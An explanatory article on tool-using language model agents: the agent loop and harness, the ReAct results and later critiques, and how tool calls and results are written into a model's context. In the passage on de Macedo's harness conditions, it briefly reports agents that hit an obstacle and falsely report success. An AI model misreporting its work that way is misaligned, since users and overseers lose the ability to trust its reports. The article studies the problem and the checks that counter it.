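# How tool-using language model agents combine their own output with tool results

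## What a tool-using agent is and how its loop runs

A language model agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by calling other software, reading the results and continuing from there. That software might search the web, run a command or change a file. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the most familiar kind. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests and reports back. The agent works only from text, much of which the model wrote itself.

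People used the word "agent" for years without agreeing on what it meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports crowdsourcing 211 definitions on Twitter and settles on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

### What the model does by itself

A language model takes text and produces text to follow it. Given "the cat sat on the", an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, it will almost certainly produce "mat". The same ability lets a large model follow a question with an answer, or a bug report with a fix. The model processes text as *tokens*, whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The *context* is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens in the context and the output combined,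 as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The model has "no memory between calls, and no loop", according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because a program puts the whole conversation back into the context each time the user sends a message.

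Providers will now store the conversation for a developer. OpenAI's documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", but OpenAI also offers settings that keep earlier messages on its servers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a similar feature in beta. Developers then don't have to resend the earlier messages, but the model still has to process them, and OpenAI bills for them as input on every request.

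### Tools, and the program that runs them

If a user asks for today's temperature in Leeds, a model that only writes text can give a number that may be plausible for the season, but it cannot check the actual temperature. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists today's weather, current prices and the contents of a database among the things that need a tool.

A *tool* is a function that a program makes available to the model. The model reads the tool's name, a plain-language description and the list of arguments it takes. To use the tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run that function with particular arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. The *harness*, the program that surrounds the model, recognises the request, runs the function and adds text called the *tool result* to the context. The harness also runs the loop and assembles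 the context.

The model never receives the function's code, so it could not tell a weather function that queried a weather station from one that returned random numbers until the numbers became implausible.

Not all tools interact with the outside world. The Codex tool list that Bolin prints includes a shell for running commands, a web search and a weather service that the user has connected. It also includes a tool for updating the task plan, whose main argument is a plan the model has written.

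### The loop in seven lines

With those parts in place, the basic agent is short enough to write out:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output has no tool call: show it to the user and stop
    result = run the tool call
    append result to context
```

The fourth and last lines matter most here because they add the model's output and the tool's result to the end of the same text, all of which the model reads on the next call. In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin explains that this saves computation, because the provider can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged opening. The context grows with every step, and a task with hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window.

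According to *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), early agents were little more than a loop in the style of ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. Much larger programs still use this loop. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (*Harness Engineering*, 2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding, and found the loop at the centre of nine. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python and has a single tool, a command shell, and no limit on the length of its message list.

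The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, and nothing in the seven lines checks whether the work is finished. Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". In the bare loop, that message would end the run even if the file didn't exist. Working harnesses add other ways to stop, such as a cap on the number of steps or on the money spent. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, both caps are off in its developer kit unless the developer sets them.

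### A worked example: which city is warmer?

Suppose a user wants to know whether Leeds or Turin is warmer today, and the harness gives the model one tool, `get_weather`. The context holds eight lines by the end of the run.

| Line | What it holds | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, and a description of `get_weather`, which takes a city and returns its current weather | harness |
| 2 | The question: is Leeds or Turin warmer today? | user |
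| 3 | A remark that the answer depends on both temperatures, so Leeds first | model |
| 4 | A tool call: `get_weather("Leeds")` | model |
| 5 | A tool result: 9 °C, light rain | harness |
| 6 | A tool call: `get_weather("Turin")` | model |
| 7 | A tool result: 14 °C, clear | harness |
| 8 | The answer: Turin, at 14 °C against 9 °C in Leeds | model |

The harness called the model three times. On the first call, the model read lines 1 and 2 and wrote lines 3 and 4. On the second, it read lines 1 to 5 and wrote line 6. On the third, it read lines 1 to 7 and wrote the answer. Line 3 is a *thought*, text the model writes to reason with, which changes only the context. The temperature in Leeds is available to the model on the third call only because line 5 is still in the context.

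The right-hand column shows who put the words into the context. The context also contains markers for whose text follows, and these may not match the column. In Willison's one-city version of this example, the weather for San Francisco comes back on a line marked as the user's. A person may also have written a line marked as the model's, since Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier "assistant" messages themselves.

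"Harness" is the loosest of the three labels. The harness placed line 5 in the context, but the figure of 9 °C came from a weather service. At other times, no tool has run and the harness writes the result itself. For instance, if the user's settings forbid a tool, the model receives a rejection message as the tool result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions by the builder of one such program, sorts the ways a tool call can end into 13 classes, and the harness must supply a stand-in result for every abnormal ending. These stand-ins can be wrong. In one of Joshi's cases, the harness starts reading a file before the model's reply is complete, the reply then ends in a refusal, and the model receives a "not run" result even though the read did run.

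### Model, harness, framework, agent

Developers often describe an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic uses this division in the glossary for its coding product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness affects an agent's performance a good deal. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another, though nobody matched the computing budgets. A stronger comparison in the same paper used the same model and the same 169 tasks throughout, and a package of changes to the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

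An *agent framework* is a software library for building agents; LangChain is the best known. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish a framework, which a developer imports, from a harness, which is a running program that the developer works inside. They searched roughly four million lines of code for imports of LangChain and about a dozen rivals, and found that no agent in their sample ran on a framework and that programmers had written every loop by hand. The distinction is becoming less clear, since LangChain's makers now ship their own harness.

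Usage of "harness" is loose enough that de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposed four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

1. An agent loop, in which the next step depends on what the last one turned up. A pipeline that always retrieves, then generates, then formats does not qualify.
2. A tool interface through which the model can alter something outside itself, such as a file. Reading alone is not enough.
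3. Context management that chooses what the model reads by its content. Chopping off old text when the window fills up fails this condition.
4. At least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on tool calls or a program that re-runs the tests. A log fails, because it does not change what happens.

Six well-known coding agents pass the test. De Macedo chose them because they were harnesses, and concedes that this makes the result almost tautological. The test is more useful for what it excludes, such as a code editor's autocomplete feature.

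Applied strictly, though, the four conditions exclude many small programs. The seven-line program above fails the third and fourth, and it also fails the second if its only tool is a weather tool. Mini-SWE-Agent should fail the third because its list of messages keeps growing, yet Barbaste and colleagues, who adopt the core of de Macedo's definition, count it as a harness. De Macedo's own paper also counts a minimal loop that re-runs a test suite after each step, although nothing in the description of that loop selects what the model reads. The four conditions are more convincing as a list of a harness's jobs than as a test of what counts as one. Other authors divide the jobs differently. Gertler and colleagues count eight components, and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) breaks the runtime into parts that include a context manager and an action interface. The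 plain sense of "harness", the program around the model that runs the loop, executes tools and assembles the context, covers both small and large cases.

The fourth condition addresses a problem de Macedo describes, in which an agent hits an obstacle and, instead of admitting it, reports a success that never happened. According to de Macedo, instructing the model not to do this is the weakest available control, and a sounder one is ordinary code that checks the agent's claim against the actual state of things. Such code is feasible when the claim is that the tests pass, but harder to write when the claim is about what a document means or why a program crashed.

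### Findings and guesses in one context

Suppose that in the two-cities example the model does not call the tool again after line 5. Instead, it writes that Turin is usually about five degrees warmer than Leeds, which would put it at 14 °C, and answers that Turin is warmer, at 14 °C against 9 °C. The answer matches line 8 exactly, and the harness stops because it finds no tool call.

If the user then asks whether Turin is warmer than Rome, the next context contains a temperature for Leeds from the weather service and one for Turin that didn't come from any instrument. Both have the same form and unit. In a context this short, a careful reader could still trace the 14 °C back to the remark about what Turin is usually like. After a few hundred tool calls, that would take real work. It matters most that the model can trace the figure, and it has only the text in its context to go on.

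The harness can record where each line came from when it appends the line to the context. Harnesses mostly use such distinctions to control actions. In Joshi's design, the model's output and the content of tool results are both untrusted, and a permission layer decides which requests may run. Deciding whether to believe a sentence in the context is a separate problem. Gertler and colleagues observe that tool outputs are usually treated as evidence. Some are evidence, but others are refusal notices written by the harness, or results of calls whose argument was the model's own plan. All of these become text in the same context, which leaves open how to distinguish a finding from a guess.

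## ReAct and the evidence for interleaving reasoning with action

Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published *ReAct* (short for "reasoning and acting"), which introduced the method behind the basic agent loop, in October 2022. They tested whether a model acts better when it can write out its reasoning between actions, and whether it reasons more accurately when it can look things up. They also counted by hand how often the model made up facts with and without a search tool. That count is the best early evidence that tool results keep a model from inventing facts.

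### Earlier systems

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser, in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote. The model began each step with a fresh context summarising the browser's state, so it had no growing record of its own reasoning. When it quoted a passage, the program checked that the words were on the page and stored them with the page's title and domain name. The model wrote its answer using only the question and the stored quotations.

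*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that used a language model to choose among a kitchen robot's trained skills. The model estimated how likely each skill was to be the right next step, and a separately trained function estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current state. SayCan multiplied the two estimates, ran the skill with the highest product and added that skill's description to the prompt. It didn't add the outcome, so if the robot dropped the sponge, the prompt still listed "pick up the sponge" among the steps taken.

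In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) criticised SayCan for assuming that every step succeeds. Their system added text feedback to the prompt, such as whether the last skill had worked, which objects were in view, or how a person had answered the model's question. In a simulation with added noise, reports of success and failure raised the success rate at putting blocks into matching bowls from 56% to 70%, although they didn't help on every task.

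Yao and colleagues built on Inner Monologue, which they regard as the first closed loop of this kind. They argued that its "monologue" contained little reasoning and mostly described the surroundings and what the robot still had to do.

### Thoughts and observations in the same context

ReAct treats thinking as one more kind of action. In the paper's notation, the agent receives an observation `o_t` at step `t` and takes an action `a_t` from `A`, the set of actions the environment accepts, such as a search. The language model is the *policy* `π`, which gives the probability of each action in a given context.

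```
context:            c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)
policy:             π(a_t | c_t)
enlarged actions:   Â = A ∪ L
after a thought:    c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t),   with â_t in L
```

After the model takes an action from `A`, the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the context. A thought comes from `L`, the set of everything the model could write in ordinary language. It produces no observation, so only the thought is added to the context.

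Thoughts and observations are therefore in the same sequence, and the formalism doesn't require the model to give an observation more weight than a thought. In the question-answering tasks, the prompts did label them, for example as "Thought 2" and "Observation 2". In the household game described below, the program replied "OK." to every thought, true or false, where an observation would normally appear.

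The researchers' main model was PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They put a few complete runs written by people into its prompt as examples to imitate, and did not train it to work this way. One example asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends. The first search result doesn't mention an eastern sector, so in the next thought the agent notes the gap and proposes looking up the phrase. The lookup leads to the High Plains. A search for the High Plains turns up two regions of that name, and the agent picks the American one in another thought. The last observation gives a range of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, which the agent repeats in a final thought and submits as the answer.

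The thoughts in this example plan the next search or restate the last result. By the end, the elevation range is in the context twice, once in the text retrieved from Wikipedia and once in the thought that leads to the answer.

### Results with PaLM-540B

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on four benchmarks. Answering a HotpotQA question requires two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER consists of claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For both, the model could search for a Wikipedia page and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence on the page containing a given phrase, or submit an answer. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household chores by typing commands. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that fits a customer's description.

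| Benchmark | Reasoning alone | Acting alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact matches | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER, accuracy | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld, success, best of six prompts | not tested | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop, success | not tested | 30.1% | 40.0% |

These scores are now of historical interest. Even at the time, systems trained specifically for each task scored higher, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

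ReAct beat acting alone on all four benchmarks, but on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than a model that reasoned without tools. The search tool was weak by design, and PaLM had already learned a good deal of Wikipedia. The best prompting results came from combining the two methods. On HotpotQA, the researchers ran ReAct first. If it hadn't answered within seven steps, they sampled 21 chains of reasoning without tools and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 35.1%.

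The gains were larger in ALFWorld. ReAct averaged a 57% success rate over its six prompts and beat acting alone with each one. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of the task. In one game it picked up a knife, tried to clean it before going to the sink, and then repeated the same sequence of failed commands.

A further experiment imitated Inner Monologue, whose style Yao and colleagues describe as dense external feedback. ReAct reached 71% and the imitation 53%, again taking the best of six prompts. For the imitation, the researchers rewrote the thoughts in their own example runs so that they only broke down the current goal and named the current subgoal. They left out thoughts about whether a subgoal was complete, what should come next, and where in a house an object is likely to be. The simulator responded to commands in the same way in both versions, so the 18-point gap shows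 the value of richer thoughts, not how thoughts compare with external feedback.

In one of the imitation's runs, the model had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It wrote "I need to find a clean knife" three times, then picked up a knife and put it on the countertop without washing it. It kept trying to put the knife down while the simulator returned "Nothing happens." Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean, although no observation had described it that way. The run isn't typical, because the restricted thoughts did better than ReAct's on cleaning tasks overall, at 68% against 58%.

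### The hand count of invented facts

ReAct and reasoning alone scored similarly on HotpotQA. To see why, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method, labelled them by hand, and found that the two methods failed for very different reasons.

| Cause of failure | Reasoning alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error, including getting stuck repeating steps | 16% | 47% |
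| Search returned nothing useful | does not apply | 23% |
| Acceptable answer that did not match the label | 28% | 29% |

When ReAct used a search tool, none of its labelled failures were attributed to invented facts or reasoning. Such inventions also appeared in only 6% of its correct answers, compared with 14% without the tool. This suggests that tool results *ground* the model, meaning they tie its claims to something outside its own output.

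ReAct invented less but made more reasoning errors. The model frequently repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token. Whatever the cause, the model was repeating its own text, an early example of errors leading to more errors. The two effects roughly cancelled, and ReAct ended up two points behind on HotpotQA.

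Finding no inventions in 50 wrong runs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and the researchers probably labelled fewer than 50, since percentages such as 47 and 23 cannot come from exactly 50 runs. The label percentages add up to about 100%, which suggests that each run received only one label. If a search came back empty and the model then guessed, a labeller could reasonably have counted the failure as a search error rather than an invention.

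One of ReAct's successes shows how such a guess can happen. The question was which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The search for San Marco returned an article about the district of Venice, and the search for About Time returned no page and no similar titles. The model then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film, concluded "So San Marco came out first," and submitted San Marco, which the benchmark marked as correct. The model had compared part of a city with a film, and it had taken the film's date from memory. Yao and colleagues labelled the run a false positive, which the score alone would not have revealed.

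So tool results made invention rarer when the search worked, but an empty result left a gap that the model could fill from memory.

### Which part of the prompt did the work?

Two years later, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) at Arizona State University questioned how much the thoughts contributed to ReAct's success at acting. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they kept the ALFWorld set-up and changed the worked examples in the prompt. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a revised version, added WebShop, more models and tests of acting without thoughts.

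The researchers varied three things, including whether thoughts were interleaved with actions. In ReAct's examples, a thought such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it" appears just after the agent finds the bottle. The researchers gathered all such thoughts into a single plan at the start, where this one was reworded as "Once I find a spraybottle".

They also varied the content of the thoughts. In a placebo condition, they replaced the useful guidance with generic advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another condition, the examples included two failed commands, each followed by the simulator's response, "Nothing happens."

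Finally, the researchers varied how closely the examples resembled the task. ReAct's prompts always gave examples of the same type of chore the model had to do. The researchers either replaced object names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or took both examples from a different type of chore. The table gives ALFWorld success rates from the revised version.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
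|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 34.3% | 44% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Examples with failed commands | 43.3% | 47% | 60% | 53.3% |
| Synonyms in the examples | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50% |
| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

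The last row is the strongest evidence against ReAct. Every model's success rate fell to single digits when neither example matched the task, even though the different types of chore share up to 80% of their actions. In a related test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere but the task required putting two there. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples, not reasoning about the task.

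The case against interleaving is weaker. Writing the whole plan at the start helped all the GPT models and slightly hurt Claude 3 Opus. But ALFWorld changes only when the agent changes it, so a general plan written at the start stays valid, and Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that this variation depends on that condition. In the Colorado question, however, an agent can't plan to search for the High Plains until they appear in the lookup result.

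The study's claim about the content of the thoughts is stronger than its numbers support. Placebo thoughts made little difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo and may have helped GPT-4, but they cut Claude 3 Opus's score from 56.6% to 30%. Claude and GPT-4 each played only 60 games per condition, so a score of 30% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but a 27-point drop is still hard to attribute to chance. The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered a good deal for Claude, the strongest ReAct performer in the table.

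The similarity of the examples cannot explain PaLM's original gain from 45% to 71% either. Yao and colleagues made the acting-alone prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same example runs, so both prompts matched the task equally well. Similarity may explain why both methods worked at all, but the gain must have another cause. Perhaps PaLM in particular benefited from the thoughts, since GPT-4 scored 70% without them and 26.7% with them. Google has since retired PaLM, so nobody can rerun the original comparison.

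The study also altered the thoughts in the examples, but the model still wrote its own thoughts during the game. These were often a poor guide to action. The command that followed a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Yao and colleagues once edited thoughts during a run, deleting an invented sentence from one and adding hints to a later one, and a game that had ended in failure now ended in success. This shows that a thought can steer a run, but the evidence comes from a single game.

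Some of the other results mostly reflect output format. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld under every condition because it wrote justifications before its commands, and the program couldn't parse the output. In WebShop, nearly every condition scored between 1% and 8%, too low to rank the prompts.

None of the variations altered the simulator's replies during the test games. The researchers also chose not to test question answering, where Yao and colleagues had counted invented facts. The brittleness study therefore weakens the claim that thoughts made ReAct good at acting, but it doesn't affect the claim that search results made it less likely to invent facts.

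### After models were trained to reason and call tools

Yao and colleagues had already tried replacing prompt examples with training. They collected 3,000 ReAct runs that ended in correct answers and trained smaller versions of PaLM on them. When only prompted, the small models did worse with ReAct than with any of the other three methods. After training, ReAct was the best of the four, and the 62-billion-parameter model outscored the 540-billion-parameter model under every prompting method. Because they selected runs only by the final answer, a run like the San Marco one could have ended up in the training data.

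Developers now routinely train large models on such runs. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) divides reasoning from action as ReAct does. The harness appends written reasoning directly to the history, but it runs code to obtain an observation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax has used its training system with hundreds of agent programs and thousands of tool-call formats. A model with that much training should depend far less on two well-chosen examples than the models in the brittleness study did.

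Training also made it easier to test whether earlier thoughts matter. In ReAct's formalism, a thought always stays in the context. Many current models write their reasoning in a separate field, which the harness can either send back on the next call or leave out. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives a rule for each case, shown here in simplified notation:

```
kept:      history_{t+1} = history_t + reasoning_t + action_t + tool result_t
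dropped:   history_{t+1} = history_t + action_t + tool result_t
```

Unlike the placebo experiment, this comparison removes thoughts that the model wrote about the task. MiniMax (2025) found that its M2 model scored higher on every benchmark it listed when earlier reasoning was kept. On Tau², which tests tool use in customer-service conversations, M2 scored 87 with earlier reasoning and 64 without it. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, it scored 44.0 with earlier reasoning and 31.4 without it. The difference was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, where the scores were 69.4 and 67.2. *DeepTool* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved another system's results on all seven benchmarks.

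The explanation offered for both systems is that a model without its earlier reasoning must keep rebuilding its partial conclusions from the tool results. That is plausible, but there may be a second cause. MiniMax designed M2 to work with its reasoning kept, so the model had less chance to learn to work without it.

The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of task. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations where the model had a goal but no tool results to read. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered its average scores in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, and helped only in bargaining.

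*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a newer experiment that comes closer to ReAct's original comparison. Its system for solving visual puzzles gives the model a "think" tool, a scratchpad for private notes. Removing the tool cut the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75% and the cost by 32%. Without the tool, the system still scored well above a single model call with written reasoning, which solved 30%. Most of that advantage came from dividing the work into roles and running code to check candidate answers. The experiment can't separate the value of a private scratchpad from the value of writing more text before acting, so part of the question behind the placebo thoughts is still open.

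Thinking can also make tool use worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares runs with and without explicit thinking by an orchestrator, the model that decides which tools to call. In some failures, the thinking orchestrator did a calculation in its reasoning instead of calling the code tool and reached a confident but wrong answer. In others, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible before trying to fetch it.

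The failures hardest to reconcile with the grounding argument are those in which the orchestrator did search. Its thinking brought up a strong prior belief, and it wrote a query to confirm it, while the version without thinking used a neutral query and found the answer in one call. The slanted query still returned real tool results, but the model's guess had determined which evidence entered the context.

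## How tool calls and results are written into the model's context

In ReAct's question-answering prompts, a label such as "Observation 2" marked where the model's text ended and text from Wikipedia began. The label was ordinary text, so a model shown a few example runs could also generate it. Later formats replaced these labels with structured data and reserved markers, and developers trained models to use them. A harness can now match each result to its call. The formats still record very little about how a tool produced its result.

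### Calls written as plain text

Suppose the two-cities agent works in the older way. Its instructions describe `get_weather` and ask the model to write a tool's name after "Action:" and the argument after "Action Input:". The model writes both lines for Leeds. No tool has run yet, but in every example given to the model, the next line starts with "Observation:". If nothing stops the model, it will probably write that line too, with a made-up but believable temperature.

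A *stop sequence* prevents this. The harness sends this string with the prompt, and generation ends as soon as the model produces it. Code called a *parser* then looks for the expected labels and extracts the tool's name and the argument. The harness runs the function and writes the observation itself.

LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a ready-made agent of this kind, uses "Observation:" as a stop sequence by default. The documented reason is "to avoid hallucinates", meaning observations that the model invents. Developers can turn the stop sequence off for models that don't support one. Only the parser can then keep an invented observation out of the context, and a careless parsing rule can let one through. LangChain now describes this agent as old and poorly suited to production.

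Anthropic once recommended a similar method, explained in its *Legacy tool use*. The developer describes the functions in the prompt, and the model writes its call between a pair of tags, with the closing tag as the stop sequence. The developer's program then runs the function and pastes the result back between another pair of tags. For example, to find General Motors' share price, the model calls one function to get the company's ticker symbol, then passes the symbol to a second function. Anthropic advised against offering more than three to five tools this way.

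### Calls as structured data

In the structured form, the developer gives each tool a *schema*, a machine-readable description of its arguments and their types. The schema for `get_weather` might require one string argument, `location`. The provider returns the model's reply already divided into text and tool calls, so the harness no longer has to search prose for a decision. The arguments are written in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Anthropic tells developers that if they are writing a text pattern to extract a decision from the model's output, that decision should have been a tool call.

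The model reads and writes a single sequence of tokens. Providers usually hide the format of this sequence, but OpenAI's guide to the harmony format (2025) documents it for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. The tool schemas become short function definitions in one of the opening messages. Each message has a header with its author's role, and reserved tokens mark where the header and the content begin. To call a tool, the model puts the function's name in the header as the recipient, writes the arguments, and finishes with a token reserved for ending calls. Generation then stops, and the harness adds the result as a new message, with the tool's name in place of a role.

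The stop sequence is still used, now as a reserved token. This token has its own number in the vocabulary, so a program can distinguish it from ordinary text containing the same characters. A separate field, the *channel*, separates the model's private reasoning from its answer to the user.

Software still has to parse all this correctly. In a post on LangChain's forum, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent that handled short tasks well but sometimes produced a raw, unparsed call on questions needing about five or more tool calls. The framework treated the call as the final answer and ended the run. The developer had not found the cause after weeks of trying, but the report shows how an unparsed call meets the loop's ordinary stopping rule, because the harness detects no tool call in the message.

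Small errors in what the harness sends to the model also matter. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a prompt in the wrong format will at the very least make function calling worse. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VerlTool*, a system for training tool-using models, found that converting a call and its result to tokens separately sometimes gives a different sequence from joining the two strings first, because characters on either side of the boundary merge into one token. Joining them first can therefore replace tokens the model generated with different ones.

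### Reading a README file in Codex

Bolin's account of Codex gives an example of one request in the structured form. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file, and the model starts by reading the file. In the second call to the model, the harness sends a list of eight items.

| Item | Type | Written by | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | messages | harness, from templates and settings | permissions, the developer's and user's standing instructions, the current directory |
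| 5 | message | user | the request for a diagram |
| 6 | `reasoning` | model | a readable summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning |
| 7 | `function_call` | model | a call to the `shell` tool to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file |
| 8 | `function_call_output` | harness | the text of the README |

Items 7 and 8 carry the same `call_id`, which links the result to the call. Without it, a harness that ran several calls at once would have to match results to calls by their order. The harness also sends item 6 back to OpenAI with the others, although it can read only the summary. The rest of the reasoning is encrypted, but OpenAI's server can decrypt it, so the model continues from that reasoning.

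The schema for `shell` declares the command as a list, but the call in Bolin's example supplies a single string, perhaps because the listing is simplified. A schema constrains a call only if some program enforces it. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation for another agent framework, describes a harness that checks every call against its schema before running it and returns any failure to the model as an error result.

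Item 8 is a faithful copy of the README, but the README may be inaccurate. A programmer or an earlier run of Codex may have written it, and item 8 would be identical either way.

### Why the harness adds text and avoids editing it

The first call contained items 1 to 5, and the second contains the same five followed by three new ones. This makes the old prompt an exact *prefix* of the new one, so the provider can reuse its earlier work. This reuse, called *prompt caching*, works because a model's internal calculations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If one token near the beginning changes, the provider has to process everything after it again.

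The saving grows quickly with the length of a run. Suppose each of `n` steps adds `k` tokens:

```
tokens processed without caching:  k + 2k + ... + nk = k·n(n+1)/2
tokens processed with caching:     n·k
```

Over 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the model processes about five million tokens without caching and 100,000 with it. These totals leave out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which caching does not remove, but the difference is still large enough to affect how people design harnesses.

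According to Bolin, the Codex team once introduced a bug by listing some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses even though the tools were the same. When a user changes the permissions or working directory during a conversation, Codex leaves the original message unchanged and appends a new one. Other providers create similar incentives. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* notes that changing whether the model may or must use a tool invalidates the cached messages.

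Some formats require edits to earlier context. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to keep the reasoning while the model is still calling tools and to remove it after the final answer. The next prompt then matches the old one only up to the first piece of deleted reasoning.

With caching, appending a correction also takes less computation than editing the original mistake. Suppose the model guessed 14 °C for Turin at step 3 and the weather service reported 11 °C at step 40. If the new figure is appended, the guess stays in the context and the model reads both on every later call. Deleting or relabelling the guess would force the provider to reprocess the 37 steps after it.

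### The same exchange in Anthropic's format

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format that follows the same logic but uses roles differently. The model's message has the role "assistant" and contains a `tool_use` block with an `id`, the tool's name and its input. The harness replies with a `tool_result` block that repeats the `id`. If the tool failed, the harness can set `is_error` to true and put the error message in place of the result.

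The `tool_result` block is sent in a message with the role "user", so in Willison's weather example only the block's type distinguishes a reading of "15 degrees" from the person's question. Strands Agents also has only two roles, and its user messages can contain tool results.

| | LangChain's ReAct agent | Codex | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call | text after "Action:" | `function_call` item | `tool_use` block in an assistant message |
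| The result | text after "Observation:" | `function_call_output` item | `tool_result` block in a user message |
| What joins them | position in the text | `call_id` | `tool_use_id` |

Anthropic runs the code for some tools, including web search, on its own servers. The model may search, read and search again several times before the developer's program receives anything. The program then receives a record of the calls and their results, but it cannot check or label a result before the model reads it.

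### Tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets a separate program, called a server, offer tools to any harness that supports it. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema. The harness adds these to the tools the model already has. In Codex, a forecast tool from a weather server appears as `mcp__weather__get-forecast`. When the model calls it, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request with the arguments and puts the reply into the context as a tool result.

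Under the specification, servers should list their tools in the same order every time, partly to help with prompt caching. They can also publish an *output schema*, which might require a weather result to contain the temperature as a number.

The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so Model Context Protocol (2026) describes each request as independent. A server that needs to keep state between calls gives the model an identifier to pass back. In the specification's shopping example, one tool creates a basket and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must include when it calls another tool to add an item. The server therefore receives its own identifier back as text the model has written. It can compare the identifier with its records and report an error if the model has copied it wrongly. No server makes this check when a model miscopies a temperature from an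 earlier result into its next thought.

### What the format records and what it omits

These formats record how text reached the context. A result includes the name of its tool or an identifier for the call, and sometimes a failure flag. MCP results can also have annotations for the intended audience, priority and last-modified date. There is no standard field for how the server produced the content.

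Three weather servers could all return 14 °C for Turin, one by reading an instrument, another by calculating a typical value from thirty years of records, and the third by asking a language model what the temperature probably is today. All three replies satisfy a schema that requires a number, and the text added to the model's context can be identical. A developer could label the tools by kind, but the protocol doesn't require it. The server's name doesn't help much either, since the official library documentation, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, describes the name attached to each result as "self-reported and unverified" and restricts it to display, logging and debugging.

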